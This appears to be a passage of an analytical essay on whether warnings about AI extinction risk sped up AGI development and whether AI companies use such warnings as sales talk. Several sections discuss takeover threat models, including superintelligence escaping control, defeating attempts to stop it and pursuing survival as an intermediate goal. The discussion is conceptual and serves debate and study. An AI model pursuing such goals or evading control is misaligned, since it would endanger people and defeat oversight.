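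Something like ChatGPT might have been built without OpenAI. Google had built a powerful language model, PaLM, by April 2022, but had not released it as a product. It announced its own chatbot, Bard, in February 2023, about ten weeks after ChatGPT appeared. Google clearly had most of the technology, which supports the view that AGI research did not depend on OpenAI, but it seems to have needed a push to release a product. One forum writer guessed that Google was only about six months from releasing something anyway, in which case the push mattered much less.

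Conjecture argues more generally that small accelerations are dangerous because progress is exponential for long stretches, so a slight gain early on can bring catastrophe "significantly earlier". The effect is less alarming if the gain happens only once. Suppose that AI capability doubles every year and that one project raises it by 10 per cent. Every later milestone then comes about seven weeks sooner (log₂ 1.1 ≈ 0.14 years). That lead stays the same however early the project was, even though the difference in capability keeps growing.

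The project brings AGI forward much more if it speeds up growth itself, for example by attracting investors. If AGI is ten doublings away, going from 1 to 1.1 doublings a year brings it forward by eleven months. Conjecture also warns, surely rightly, that small effects add up when many people excuse them in the same way. If fifty researchers each save AI companies a week, together they save them almost a year.

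### Estimates of the speed-up

Most of the published estimates come from debates on AI safety and effective altruism forums. The estimates do not all measure the same thing.

| What supposedly caused the speed-up | Estimate | What it rests on |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's release of ChatGPT | 1 to 4 weeks | A guess at how much it increased investment |
| Anthropic's existence, over about nine months | 3 to 5 months | The belief that competition made OpenAI release ChatGPT and GPT-4 earlier |
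| Yudkowsky and Bostrom, as of 2025 | 6 months to a year | The judgement that technical people already knew about thinking machines from Kurzweil, science fiction and chess computers |
| The effective altruism movement | "A couple" of years, as a possibility | The money and talent that went to DeepMind and OpenAI |
| OpenAI's decisions to enlarge its models and train them on human feedback | 3 to 7 years | The impression that few other organisations would have tried either |
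| The rationalist movement and its allies | About 5 years on average | No stated method |

These figures range from one week to seven years, partly because they describe how much later different things would have arrived. The estimate of three to seven years is for a system like ChatGPT, and its author said it was not a confident number. The estimate of one to four weeks is for AGI. In another exchange, someone objected that it is "a big leap" to assume that releasing a product some months early brings AGI forward by the same number of months. The person who had estimated three to five months for Anthropic replied that early products attract money and talent, so the effect on AGI could be even larger.

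Some people have suggested that the movement brought AGI forward by ten years or more, which is at the upper end of the estimates. A participant who thought the movement had done real harm still gave only about a 3 per cent chance that the effect was over a decade, because computing would have become cheap enough in that time for someone to try building AGI.

Only the estimate for ChatGPT has much arithmetic behind it. It comes from an argument in the comments on Christiano's post about reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rate a model's answers and training makes the preferred kinds of answer more likely. Christiano had worked on RLHF to make AI safer. He argued that safety research usually accounts for a small part of the progress in AI's abilities, because few people do it and they are not trying to speed AI up. He also thought that others would increasingly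 have adopted RLHF on their own.

A critic replied that RLHF had made ChatGPT a success, and that ChatGPT had done as much for AI as an extra $10 billion of investment. The critic doubted that anyone else had been about to do the same, because only Anthropic had set up similar training in the year and a half since GPT-3. The gap was actually closer to two and a half years, which strengthens the critic's argument.

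The critic put all AI investment in 2023 at $200 billion to $500 billion, so an extra $10 billion would add 2 to 5 per cent. If progress rose in proportion to spending, a year of this extra investment would bring progress forward by one to three weeks. A reply defending Christiano's position assumed diminishing returns and put the gain from a single year at under a week. It estimated a gain of one to four weeks from all the effects of ChatGPT's release. The critic thought that money drawn in by ChatGPT would go much more directly towards AGI and should count three to five times as much. Multiplying the reply's one to four weeks by that range gives three to twenty weeks.

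The critic gave some weight to the possibility that ChatGPT started a race, but this calculation leaves it out. Both sides were also guessing in early 2023, before spending on AI rose far above anything they discussed. If ChatGPT caused even a modest part of that growth, the $10 billion figure is much too low.

*Shutting Down the Lightcone Offices* (2023) reprints messages in which Oliver Habryka, who runs the organisation behind LessWrong, wrote that people worried about AGI were responsible for "a very substantial fraction" of progress towards it. This suggested to him that they had made a substantial difference. But even if worried people did 40 per cent of the work, AGI research without them would have gone 40 per cent slower only if nobody else had filled their jobs. Habryka recognised part of this problem. He noted that these researchers might have been unusually productive because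 they were clever and open to strange ideas, but he thought it more likely that thinking about AGI all day had made them better at advancing it.

### Whether better people built it

Some people who accept that the warnings brought AGI a few years closer think the world still benefited, because founders who had heard the warnings led the field instead of indifferent firms. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all signed the 2023 statement on extinction risk from AI. Companies rarely admit such dangers in their own products, and when chief executives do, governments can regulate the industry more easily. OpenAI also promised in its charter to stop competing with any safety-conscious project that came close to building AGI first, and to help it instead.

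The lost years may also have been less useful for safety research than they seem. Before large language models existed, many researchers expected AGI to resemble a conventional computer program, and some now think that most of the safety work from that time was a dead end. On this view, the important period runs from the first models that researchers can usefully study to the arrival of AGI. Developing those models earlier could even lengthen that period. But if AGI follows language models after a fairly fixed number of years, OpenAI brought both forward by the same amount and researchers gained no extra time.

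Others doubt that the founders' concern made much difference to public opinion. Geoffrey Hinton became alarmed in 2023 after seeing what the latest models could do. He and other prominent scientists might have spoken out once models reached that level, no matter who had built them.

The main reply to this defence is that the careful founders did not keep the indifferent firms out. Microsoft could challenge Google in early 2023 because it had invested in OpenAI and could use OpenAI's models. Habryka suspected that research on RLHF, begun for safety reasons, had helped to set off an arms race between Microsoft and Google. He described Anthropic's plan as doing enough research on AI's abilities to have "a seat at the table" when AI becomes really dangerous, and then being more careful than everyone else. He thought that unless people could trust Anthropic's leaders, the company was just another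 competitor in the race.

The forum writer who estimated that OpenAI had brought AGI three to seven years closer also placed it at about the ninetieth percentile of the companies that might have existed in its place. The writer gave OpenAI credit for its charter, its unusual non-profit structure and its openness about the risks, but not for releasing ChatGPT to the public, since nearly any company with such a product would have sold it. The writer concluded that OpenAI's advantages over the alternatives did not make up for the lost years. Another participant would not have traded the whole history of LessWrong, including its explanation of the alignment problem, for five more years before AGI. But at least in principle, MIRI could have published all its work on alignment without introducing the founders of an AI company to an investor.

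## The view that the warnings are sales talk by AI companies

In September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and wrote on X that AI's own developers sincerely think it might kill everyone by the end of the decade. He added, "This is not a marketing stunt." Several commentators replied that his warning still worked as one. They argued that talk of extinction advertises the product by implying that a system powerful enough to end the world must also be able to run a business.

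People who hold this view disagree about what the companies gain. Some say the warnings attract investors and customers, some say they draw scrutiny away from the harm AI already does, and some say they lead to regulation that shuts out smaller rivals. *Views on AI aren't binary* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024) lists all of these benefits and adds easier recruitment, since the warnings make the work sound important. These benefits are somewhat at odds, because a company that frightens politicians into regulating it may also frighten its investors.

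### Criti-hype

Lee Vinsel of Virginia Tech coined the usual name for this, "criti-hype", in a 2021 essay. Richard Seymour's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (Jacobin, 2026) quotes his definition, "criticism that both feeds and feeds on hype". Vinsel was complaining mostly about outsiders, such as academics, journalists and film-makers. He thought they believed technology companies' boasts and only changed the predicted future from wonderful to dreadful. For example, someone who writes that social media can control people's minds is repeating what its salespeople tell advertisers.

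The meaning of "criti-hype" has changed since Vinsel applied it to credulous critics. Ioan Marc Jones (2026), in *Tech Bros Cry Wolf*, an article for the British campaign Pull the Plug, applies it to calculating executives and describes it as "the use of hyperbolic self-criticism to promote the power of tech". Vinsel's sense could fit Bostrom, because he described machines of immense power, but Jones's does not, because Bostrom had no such machine to sell.

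The linguist Emily Bender and the computer scientist Timnit Gebru made the argument about AI in particular. When the Future of Life Institute called for a six-month pause in March 2023, they and two co-authors replied that its letter was full of hype about powerful digital minds. They wrote that the real harms came from what companies were already doing, such as exploiting workers and taking people's data. Bender also explained wealthy people's fear of extinction in a way unrelated to marketing. Bristow and colleagues quote her remark that such people are unlikely to suffer harm from AI "unless everyone else on the planet does first".

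### Selling a machine that could kill everyone

Michael Serazio (2026), who chairs the communication department at Boston College, puts the advertising argument succinctly in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*. If AI can wipe out civilisation, he writes, "it can surely handle some work emails on your behalf". He notes that OpenAI and Anthropic both hope for trillion-dollar stock-market flotations, and thinks companies worth that much need to be selling the most powerful technology in history.

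But the people giving these warnings also say that nobody knows how to control a superintelligence, and few customers want software that disobeys them. Müller and Spielkamp, in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, a position paper for the advocacy group AlgorithmWatch, argue that investors, at least, might not mind, because profits are safe if AI stays controllable and no longer matter if it escapes control and kills everyone. Companies therefore face no near-term financial consequences from such a risk, whereas they would from a faulty product.

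A frightening warning could raise an AI company's share price. Suppose an investor values a share in an AI company and a share in a supermarket chain at $100 each. A warning then convinces the investor that there is a 10 per cent chance of everyone dying before either company pays out, and that if they survive, the AI company will earn 20 per cent more than expected. The supermarket share is now worth $90 to the investor, but the AI share is worth $108 (0.9 × $120), so the investor has more reason to buy it than before.

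The result changes if the warning also makes a government more likely to shut down the AI company, a risk supermarkets don't face. If the chance of closure is one in six and shareholders would be left with nothing, the AI share is worth $90, the same as the supermarket share. The argument therefore works best for warnings that people believe but governments ignore.

The companies' paid advertising seems to take a different line. Serazio studied more than seventy television commercials for AI and found themes such as efficiency and the empowerment of entrepreneurs. Advertisers invite viewers to let AI organise their book clubs or write their eulogies. According to Dave Karpf's *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), Anthropic can tell investors about a possible market of $30 trillion. A figure that large already suggests a powerful product, so the company has little need to make the same point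 by warning of an apocalypse.

### Distracting from present harms

Natasha Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, thinks speculation about what the chief executives believe is a waste of time. She argues that, whatever they believe, talk of existential risk is a convenient way to avoid addressing the harms that people already know about. She finds it suspicious that Altman, Amodei and Musk called for a slowdown in September 2026, just as people of different political views were uniting against data centres and schools were banning AI from classrooms.

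Müller and Spielkamp describe how the warnings might distract policymakers. If even a 1 per cent chance of extinction is multiplied by all the people who might ever live, the result outweighs any harm that affects only the present. A government that accepts this reasoning will always treat preventing extinction as more urgent than protecting people from discrimination by software. Müller and Spielkamp say their own organisation also takes long-term risks seriously, but they object to this calculation and think people can care about future generations without it.

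Lennard's example also counts against her argument. Opposition to data centres grew during more than three years in which the heads of AI companies repeatedly warned of extinction, so the warnings can't have been a very effective distraction. The political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi published survey experiments in 2025 that tested the idea on more than 10,000 people in Britain and the United States. People who read headlines about AI catastrophe became more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms. However, the experiments measured only the public's concerns, and the warnings could still distract legislatures, whose time is more limited than the public's capacity for worry.

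When Altman testified to Congress in 2023, he did the opposite of what this version predicts. Yudkowsky and Soares point out on their book's website, in *Isn’t this all just fear-mongering by AI leaders to increase status*, that he did not mention AI as a threat to humanity's existence. He raised privacy, children's safety, accuracy, disinformation, cybersecurity and economic effects with the politicians who could regulate him. These are largely the subjects that talk of extinction is supposed to distract people from.

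### Rules that only large companies can afford

David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was the White House's AI adviser until March 2026 and still advises the president on science and technology, is among the most influential people to accuse the companies of using fear to win favourable regulation. When Amodei called in September for the leading companies to slow down, Sacks told them to go ahead and slow down, writing that the easiest way to avoid building superintelligence was "for you to agree not to build it". *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Ana Maria Constantin, 2026) reports that he objected to what they wanted in return. He said that suspending antitrust law would let them "form a cartel", and he opposed an approval process that would override their liability for harmful products.

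Meredith Whittaker, the president of the messaging service Signal and a critic of the industry from the left, had made a similar point in 2023 when she observed that some of the people signing letters warning about AI could pause it themselves if they wanted to. This is a fair challenge to the companies acting together, but a company that stopped alone might lose its place to a rival.

In November Amodei asked Congress to require risk assessments and independent audits, and Sacks called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning regulation that serves the industry it is supposed to restrain. VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, quote his argument that a large company can absorb the fixed costs of compliance, especially if it sells a single family of models, but businesses that make many small custom models cannot. For example, if compliance costs $20 million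 a year, it takes 0.1 per cent of the revenue of a company that earns $20 billion and all the revenue of one that earns $20 million.

Whether this would happen depends on which companies the rules cover. Amodei's September plan for outside evaluators applied to "each frontier AI company", meaning those with the most advanced models, so it would not cover a start-up adapting a small model. But VandeHei and Allen note that safety advocates also worry about small models, especially ones that people can download and alter. If legislators extended the rules to those models, Sacks would have a much stronger case.

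Karpf also criticizes Anthropic, but he fears too little regulation, not too much as Sacks does. He believes Amodei is sincere, but says Amodei's September proposals all benefit Anthropic, partly because they would impose on its rivals the tests that Anthropic already carries out. Amodei compared his evaluators with the supervisors who sit inside banks. Karpf replied that those supervisors are effective only because a government backs them. He predicted that an evaluator with a desk at Anthropic and a fifth of its employees' pay would eventually apply for a job there.

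When Amodei asked for legislation in November, he partly met Karpf's objection but gave Sacks more to complain about. No plan could satisfy both of them. As Karpf and Sacks show, critics can easily find a commercial motive in nearly any proposal a company makes about its own regulation, whether strict or lax.

If the companies were trying to win protective laws by frightening people, they had achieved little by December 2026. VandeHei and Allen counted no new laws and no real enforcement in the eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay. The companies had signed only a voluntary accord. Maria Curi (2026), in *Washington's message to AI execs*, reported in October that Washington was losing patience with AI's leaders, who were becoming "a monumental political liability". Their lack of success doesn't prove that the companies weren't trying, and a voluntary accord burdens them less than a law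 would.

Google, OpenAI and Meta had also opposed an earlier proposal, SB 1047, a 2024 California bill that would have imposed safety rules on the most powerful models. The governor vetoed it. Their opposition is hard to reconcile with wanting any regulation. But a company that wanted rules to hurt its smaller rivals would also have opposed this bill, because it covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train and so would have burdened large companies and spared start-ups.

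### Testing the replies

In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, Scott Alexander (2026), a psychiatrist and blogger who has written about AI risk for many years, calls all of these stories "clearly false". He begins with experts who have no company to promote. He cites a survey, mostly of academics, in which over half the AI researchers saw at least a 10 per cent chance that AI would destroy or permanently disempower humanity. Yoshua Bengio, one of the three scientists who shared the 2018 Turing Award for deep learning, now campaigns about the danger. Yann LeCun, who shared the prize and now runs a $3 billion AI company, says he isn't worried.

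Alexander's other example, Geoffrey Hinton, is weaker. Alexander writes that neither Hinton nor Bengio was affiliated with a major AI company, but also that Hinton left a job at Google in 2023 to raise the alarm, so Hinton was independent only from then on. Even so, Google was no longer paying him to promote its products, and the survey does not depend on him.

This evidence refutes the idea that publicity departments invented the fear, but it is weaker evidence that the fear is useless to them. Customers discount what a company says about its own product and trust outsiders more, so a professor's warnings may promote the product better than those of the company's chief executive. Bristow and colleagues write that well-meaning academics can unintentionally promote corporate interests by talking about existential risk.

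Alexander argues that the executives were afraid of superintelligence before they had AI companies. Amodei was discussing the risk with Yudkowsky in 2013, when he did not work in the technology industry. Altman wrote in February 2015 that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity", about ten months before he and others announced OpenAI.

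Amodei is a much better example than Altman. Altman already ran Y Combinator, which invests in start-ups, and he seems to have seen AI's commercial potential early. In June 2015, while he was helping to set up OpenAI, he said publicly that AI would probably end the world, but that there would be "great companies" before it did. This could be the best evidence that he used warnings of extinction as sales talk, or it could just be a joke by someone who believed both claims.

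Early statements are also weak evidence of why an executive speaks up or keeps quiet later. In November 2023 Altman said he did not think everyone would go extinct, and his September 2024 essay about the future of AI did not mention extinction. In November 2026 he and Brockman warned in a joint memo that even a perfectly aligned AI "may also be beyond our control". Some critics suspect that he stressed the danger when OpenAI needed support and stopped when safety conflicted with profit. Or he may have changed his mind as the technology changed. But he played down the danger in the years when OpenAI was raising record sums, which would be odd if the warnings were successful advertising.

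Some people lost money, or risked losing it, to warn about superintelligence. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign a promise not to criticise it, which could have cost him $2 million in shares. OpenAI soon withdrew its threat to take back departing employees' shares, but Kokotajlo had refused before he knew it would. It is very unlikely that he took that risk to promote a company he had left.

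Coxon is a harder case. Alexander says that he probably gave up millions of dollars in shares when he left Anthropic, but Alex Shultz (2026), in *The AI Industry and Its Allies Aren’t Serious About Slowing Down*, writes that, as far as he can tell, Coxon had worked there for only a few months. Both may be right, because start-up employees normally earn their shares over several years. Someone who leaves early can give up a lot of shares, almost all of which he has been promised but has not yet earned. Shultz's complaint is more that he found Coxon's interviews vague and wanted harder evidence of what Coxon had seen inside the company.

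Neither man's sacrifice proves anything about the executives who stayed, whose shares rise in value with the company. Karpf says that Amodei "is not worried enough to delay going public". But VandeHei and Allen report that Anthropic had recently postponed the release of its most advanced models and delayed training its next one by six weeks. In a race this close, those delays are a real sacrifice, though a much smaller one than leaving.

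Alexander's last argument is that plots like these would be "incredibly dumb". The heads of most of the largest technology companies seem to have agreed. By late 2024, Musk was the only current head of such a company who said plainly that AI might destroy humanity. Jeff Bezos of Amazon had called the idea "overhyped", and Satya Nadella of Microsoft said in 2023 that he was "not at all worried about AGI showing up". According to a book by Cade Metz, Mark Zuckerberg invited Musk to a meeting in 2014 to persuade him to tone down his warnings, because Zuckerberg feared they would give lawmakers the impression that companies like Facebook might do the world harm.

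These men had as much to gain from selling powerful AI as Altman did, but they judged that reassurance was better for business. The exceptions were OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind, whose founders had been thinking about AGI for years. Sincere belief explains this pattern better than a common marketing strategy does. Another possible explanation is that these companies were newcomers and needed attention more than Amazon did.

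Yudkowsky and Soares accept on their website that chief executives may exploit talk of danger, and they call some of them two-faced. But they argue that whether a danger is profitable to discuss has no bearing on whether it is real, so people should examine the technology rather than the motives of those who sell it. Seymour, who does try to examine the technology, argues that a language model has no more goals of its own than a thermostat has, and that people who warn of AI takeover mistake a description of the model's behaviour for a cause. Jones says there is no evidence that AI can improve itself, but a month later METR's report on Anthropic's research made that claim out of date.

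Yudkowsky and Soares are right about the logic, but motives do matter to a history of who built AGI and why. They write on their page that "we" spoke to Altman and Musk before the founding of OpenAI and told them that starting it seemed foolish and likely to increase the danger. Yudkowsky recalled in 2022 that he had never met Altman, so Soares may have been the one who spoke to him. If this account is accurate, OpenAI's founders went ahead even though risk writers had asked them directly not to, in addition to publishing warnings in books and blog posts.

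### Sincere warnings that still sell

Alexander shows that the warnings are mostly sincere, but that often isn't what his opponents dispute. Seymour doesn't doubt that Coxon and his former colleagues speak in good faith, Karpf believes in Amodei's conscience, and Lennard is indifferent to what anyone believes. Serazio says that Amodei's and Coxon's fears are part of the sales pitch "intentional or not". All four are talking about the effect of the warnings, and an honest warning can raise a company's apparent value as well as a cynical one. It may even work better, because listeners can often tell when somebody is acting.

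Conversely, an executive might exaggerate the danger to impress investors and only alarm them. Evidence about motive therefore cannot establish what effect the warnings had, and evidence that a company gained from a warning would not show that anyone had planned to gain from it.

The sales-talk view overlaps with the acceleration claim, although people usually treat them as rivals. Even a sincere warning has helped to speed up AGI if it makes investors think AI is more powerful and they give the builders more money. The two views still differ over the early history, because sales talk cannot explain why anybody founded DeepMind.

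### Do warnings raise investment?

Nobody appears to have shown that warnings of extinction bring in investment or sales. No known market study measures the effect, and none of the critics quotes an investor who bought shares because a company had said its product could cause human extinction. Bristow and colleagues state as fact that talking about existential risk benefits technology companies, but they rely on editorials, journalism and other people's commentary. A few pages earlier, they list this claim among the points people disagree on.

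Serazio observes that hundreds of billions of dollars in investment followed the pause letter of March 2023. But the letter came four months after ChatGPT, and investors who could try the product had little need of a letter to see that it was powerful. Nvidia's market value rose from $421 billion to $3.4 trillion in the two years after ChatGPT appeared. During that time its chief executive, Jensen Huang, told a reporter that AI was no more worrying than a microwave oven. A company could evidently attract investors without raising fears about AI, though such fears might still have helped other companies.

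The only market evidence that any of these writers mention counts against this view. Lennard concedes that AI shares fell during the warnings of September 2026. This is weak evidence, because shares fall for many reasons and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was publicly traded at the time. Other news also makes the effect of the warnings hard to isolate. According to Shultz, the news in the days around Coxon's resignation included an apparent AI breakthrough on a famous mathematical problem, reports about military contracts and Nvidia's $12.9 billion purchase of another AI company.

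The best evidence that a warning has raised money for an AI company is still the case of Jaan Tallinn, who invested in DeepMind and Anthropic after Yudkowsky's blog posts had alarmed him. But he is a single investor, and those warnings came from neither company.

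## Why belief in catastrophe and belief in great power come together

Jaan Tallinn came to believe that AGI could end humanity, and then invested in two of the companies trying to build it. If people could fear superintelligence without thinking it would be powerful, writers warning about the risk could have alarmed readers like him without also telling them how much was at stake. The four views of this history differ first on whether anyone can believe in the danger without believing in the promise.

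### Four premises

The usual warning rests on four premises:

1. AGI is possible.
2. It may come soon.
3. It would lead to machines of immense power.
4. By default, nobody would be able to control those machines.

In *The Problem*, Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025) set out all four on behalf of MIRI. They would be uncomfortable ruling out AI more capable than any human within a year or two, and moderately surprised if it were still twenty years away. As evidence that progress will not stop at the human level, they cite the board game Go, where programs went from never beating the weakest human professionals to never losing to the strongest within a year.

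The fourth premise needs more argument than the others. Bensinger and colleagues break it into three claims: a superintelligence would very likely pursue goals, those goals would very likely be the wrong ones, and building a superintelligence with the wrong goals would be lethally dangerous. A reader could disagree with any of the three.

The case for building starts from the same three premises. A founder could use the passage about Go unchanged in a pitch to investors. The founder could then deny the fourth premise, as Ben Goertzel did when he rejected what he called the "Scary Idea", or accept that it applies to everyone else. "By default" leaves room for exceptions, so a founder who agrees that careless people would lose control of a superintelligence may conclude that careful people should build it.

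### A link that runs one way

A superintelligent AI could kill everyone only if it could defeat every attempt to stop it. Anyone who thinks an AI might kill everyone must therefore think it might be immensely powerful. The reverse does not follow, because an AI can be powerful and still do as it is told.

Let G be the event that somebody builds an immensely powerful AI, and E the event that such an AI causes human extinction. E cannot happen without G, so

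P(E) ≤ P(G).

Suppose a reader sees a 5 per cent chance that AI will become very powerful, and a warning then convinces them that there is a 10 per cent chance it will become very powerful and cause a catastrophe. They must now raise their first estimate to at least 10 per cent. A reader who already put the chance of very powerful AI at 90 per cent can raise their estimate of catastrophe from zero to 80 per cent without changing that figure. Accepting a warning therefore requires people to raise their estimate of AI's power only if they had doubted it. In 2008 most engineers did, but hardly anyone who works at a leading AI company does now.

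Most dangers offer no comparable reward. The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Extinction Risk*, which the heads of the three companies signed in 2023, called for making the risk of extinction from AI "a global priority alongside other societal-scale risks such as pandemics and nuclear war". Hardly anyone wants a pandemic, because a deadly virus has little other use. Governments want nuclear weapons because being able to destroy a city helps them get their way. Superintelligence is more tempting still, because the planning and research abilities that would let it defeat humanity would also let it run a very profitable company. Bostrom's list of abilities useful for taking over the world included making money.

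The inequality applies only to catastrophes that a superintelligence causes. A much weaker system could help a terrorist design a virus, or it could raise a false alarm that starts a nuclear war. People can fear these disasters without expecting AI to become immensely powerful, and a faulty missile alarm gives no one a reason to found a company. But the catastrophe that Yudkowsky and Bostrom described requires a superintelligence, so anyone who believes in it must also believe that AI could become immensely powerful.

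### Why a reader might stop at the third premise

Even a reader who finds the four premises equally convincing will be surer of the power than of the catastrophe, because the power depends on only the first three. Suppose the reader gives each premise an 80 per cent chance, assuming the ones before it are true. The chance that the first three are all true is then 0.8³, or about 51 per cent, and the chance that all four are true is 0.8⁴, or about 41 per cent. If the reader gives the fourth premise only 40 per cent, the chance of catastrophe falls to about 20 per cent, and the chance of immensely powerful machines that stay under control is about 31 per cent.

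Readers are likely to doubt the fourth premise most. Every impressive new model adds evidence for the first two, but nobody can watch people lose control of a superintelligence before it happens. Irving (2026) says in *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions* that the answers will come only when it is too late, and he gives about a 50 per cent chance that everyone dies because of smarter-than-human AI.

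The arguments for the fourth premise are also less familiar, even to experts. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) surveyed 111 experts and found that only 21 per cent had heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different final goals would tend to pursue some of the same intermediate goals, such as survival. The least worried experts were also the least familiar with such ideas. They may have been less worried because they didn't know the arguments, or they may have thought the subject silly and so never read about it.

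Confidence in one's own skill matters too. The first three premises describe machines, but the fourth also implies that the reader's own team would fail, which people who start companies are unusually unwilling to believe. In 1988 Arnold Cooper, Carolyn Woo and William Dunkelberg published a survey of 2,994 new business owners, of whom 81 per cent gave their own business at least a seven-in-ten chance of success. A third thought it was certain to succeed. The owners were less hopeful about other businesses like theirs.

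Investors and recruits then favor the optimists. A founder who told investors that nobody could control the product would struggle to raise money, so the builders are disproportionately people who accepted the first three premises and went no further. Resignations have a similar effect. When someone like Daniel Kokotajlo or Jacob Coxon leaves out of fear, average confidence among the remaining employees rises a little.

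Even so, some people accept the danger and stay. *Anthropic researcher says AI has over 10% chance to 'kill all humans'* (McGreevy, 2026) reports that the researcher gave this estimate, which covers the next decade, in response to a colleague who had resigned and accused the company of recklessness. Such an estimate need not stop someone from building. In the earlier threshold example, a builder who thought the gain and the loss were equally large needed only a 50 per cent chance of keeping control.

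Some readers had also learned a way of reasoning that favours bold projects. In *Why Are We Talking About Superintelligence?* (2025), the computer scientist Cal Newport describes how rationalists used expected value to argue that people should spend a lot now to prevent even a very unlikely catastrophe, if it would be bad enough. The same reasoning applies to gains, so anyone who has learned to take small chances of disaster seriously is partway to thinking like a venture capitalist. For example, a 1 per cent chance of owning a company worth $10 trillion is worth $100 billion on average.

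### Four groups of believers

People who have spoken publicly about AI fall roughly into four groups, according to whether they expect it to become immensely powerful and whether they fear serious harm from it.

| | Expects immense power | Does not expect it |
|---|---|---|
| Fears serious harm | Geoffrey Irving, Geoffrey Hinton, Yudkowsky today | Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru |
| Does not | Yann LeCun, Yudkowsky in 1997 | Satya Nadella in 2023 |

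People who hold both beliefs disagree about what to do. MIRI wants a halt, while the Anthropic researcher works for a company that builds the technology. Alexander also mentions Paul Christiano, who has spoken of a "50/50 chance of doom" soon after AI reaches the human level and who left OpenAI in 2021 to start an alignment non-profit. These figures are not very stable. Bensinger and colleagues quote Hinton as giving a 10 per cent chance of extinction within twenty years and, on another occasion, a risk of more than 50 per cent.

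The people who expect power without serious harm matter most to the acceleration claim, because a reader who accepts three premises and stops there joins this group. But the two people in the table who hold this view came to it in other ways. LeCun was working on neural networks in the 1980s, long before Bostrom or Yudkowsky wrote anything about AI, and the young Yudkowsky wanted a superintelligence to discover the meaning of life. To support the claim, one would need to find people who moved from the right-hand column to the left because of a warning.

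Bender and Gebru worry about harms that need no superintelligence, such as the exploitation of workers. The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor take a related position in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies too, so "normal" doesn't mean unimportant. They object that both utopians and pessimists treat AI as though it were a separate species. They expect AI to change the economy over decades, because organisations take a long time to rearrange their work around a new tool. They also expect people to keep control of it by fairly ordinary means, such as audits and monitoring.

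Narayanan and Kapoor also answer the example of Go. Skill decides nearly everything in a board game, so a player can improve far beyond the human level. Chance limits how well anyone can forecast world events, and they doubt that AI would do much better at it than trained people. They reject the third premise but take accidents, misuse and the concentration of power seriously. A founder who believed them would see a large business opportunity but no chance to rule the world.

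METR's finding that AI agents have sped up research at Anthropic makes this position harder to defend for AI research, but it is weaker evidence about how quickly hospitals or law firms will change.

Bristow and colleagues warn against sorting people into camps. In the usual caricature, one camp fears extinction and believes the hype about AI, while the other cares about present harms and rejects the hype. Bristow and colleagues think a root difference between the two is how likely each thinks AI is to escape control. But both camps worry about competitive pressure and weak accountability, and they support many of the same policies. The four groups in the table are also a simplification. Newport, for example, falls somewhere between the two groups on the right.

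Newport complains that Yudkowsky, in an hour-long interview about the danger of superintelligence, never explained how anyone would build one. He compares this to a scientist lecturing a bioethics conference on the best fences for a cloned tyrannosaur. If he is right, such warnings take the first three premises for granted, and listeners absorb them without hearing them defended. One reader of his essay added that talking about superintelligence as if it were inevitable makes AI seem more important than it is.

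A safety researcher replied in the comments that nobody needs proof of a danger before taking precautions, just as nobody needs proof of a fire before moving a heater away from the curtains. The researcher argued that if tens of thousands of experts were spending billions of dollars on cloning a tyrannosaur, and some of the field's founders feared human extinction, people certainly should give talks about fences. The researcher doubts that today's language models will lead to superintelligence, but gives about even odds that some method will produce it within twenty years. The reply is a convincing defence of planning for superintelligence, but it leaves open whether talking about superintelligence also makes building it more attractive.

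Newport's history is less convincing. He thinks the release of ChatGPT led rationalists to stop asking what would happen *if* superintelligence arrived and start asking what would happen *when* it did. But Yudkowsky was already planning in 2000 to develop a self-improving AI by 2010 at the latest. Newport also wrote that the best coding models struggled to produce much beyond simple demonstrations, a claim that was out of date within a year.

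### What AI researchers expect

Katja Grace and her colleagues at AI Impacts have surveyed researchers who publish at leading AI conferences four times since 2016. Their *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* covers the latest survey, from 2024. Alexander cited this survey, in which over half the respondents put the chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment at 10 per cent or more. He also reports that 72 per cent wanted safety research to have a higher priority.

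The survey also has a separate question about how good or bad the long-run effects of human-level AI will be. Respondents divide 100 per cent among five outcomes, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad", with human extinction as the example of the worst. In the 2023 wave, about 38 per cent gave at least a 10 per cent chance to an extremely bad outcome, compared with 41 to 51 per cent on the extinction questions, depending on the wording. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, the median answer to the extinction questions also varied with the wording, from 5 to 10 per cent. Comparing the "over half" of 2024 with the 38 per cent of 2023 therefore does not show that fear rose sharply.

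These researchers have considered extremely good outcomes at least as likely as extremely bad ones. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports that in the 2016 wave, the median probability was 20 per cent for an extremely good outcome and 5 per cent for an extremely bad one.

AI Impacts found in the 2023 wave that high hopes and dire concerns usually go together. Medians cannot show whether the same people expect both, because half of a group could be hopeful and the other half fearful. About 68 per cent of respondents thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, and 48 per cent of these optimists, or about a third of all respondents, gave at least a 5 per cent chance to an extremely bad outcome. Among the pessimists, 59 per cent gave at least a 5 per cent chance to an extremely good outcome.

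This fits the idea that belief in AI's power underlies both the hope and the fear, since AI would almost have to be powerful to be extremely good or extremely bad for the world. But 5 per cent is a low threshold. Someone with no idea what will happen would put 20 per cent on each of the five outcomes and so count as believing in both extremes. The result may reflect uncertainty as much as a shared belief in AI's power.

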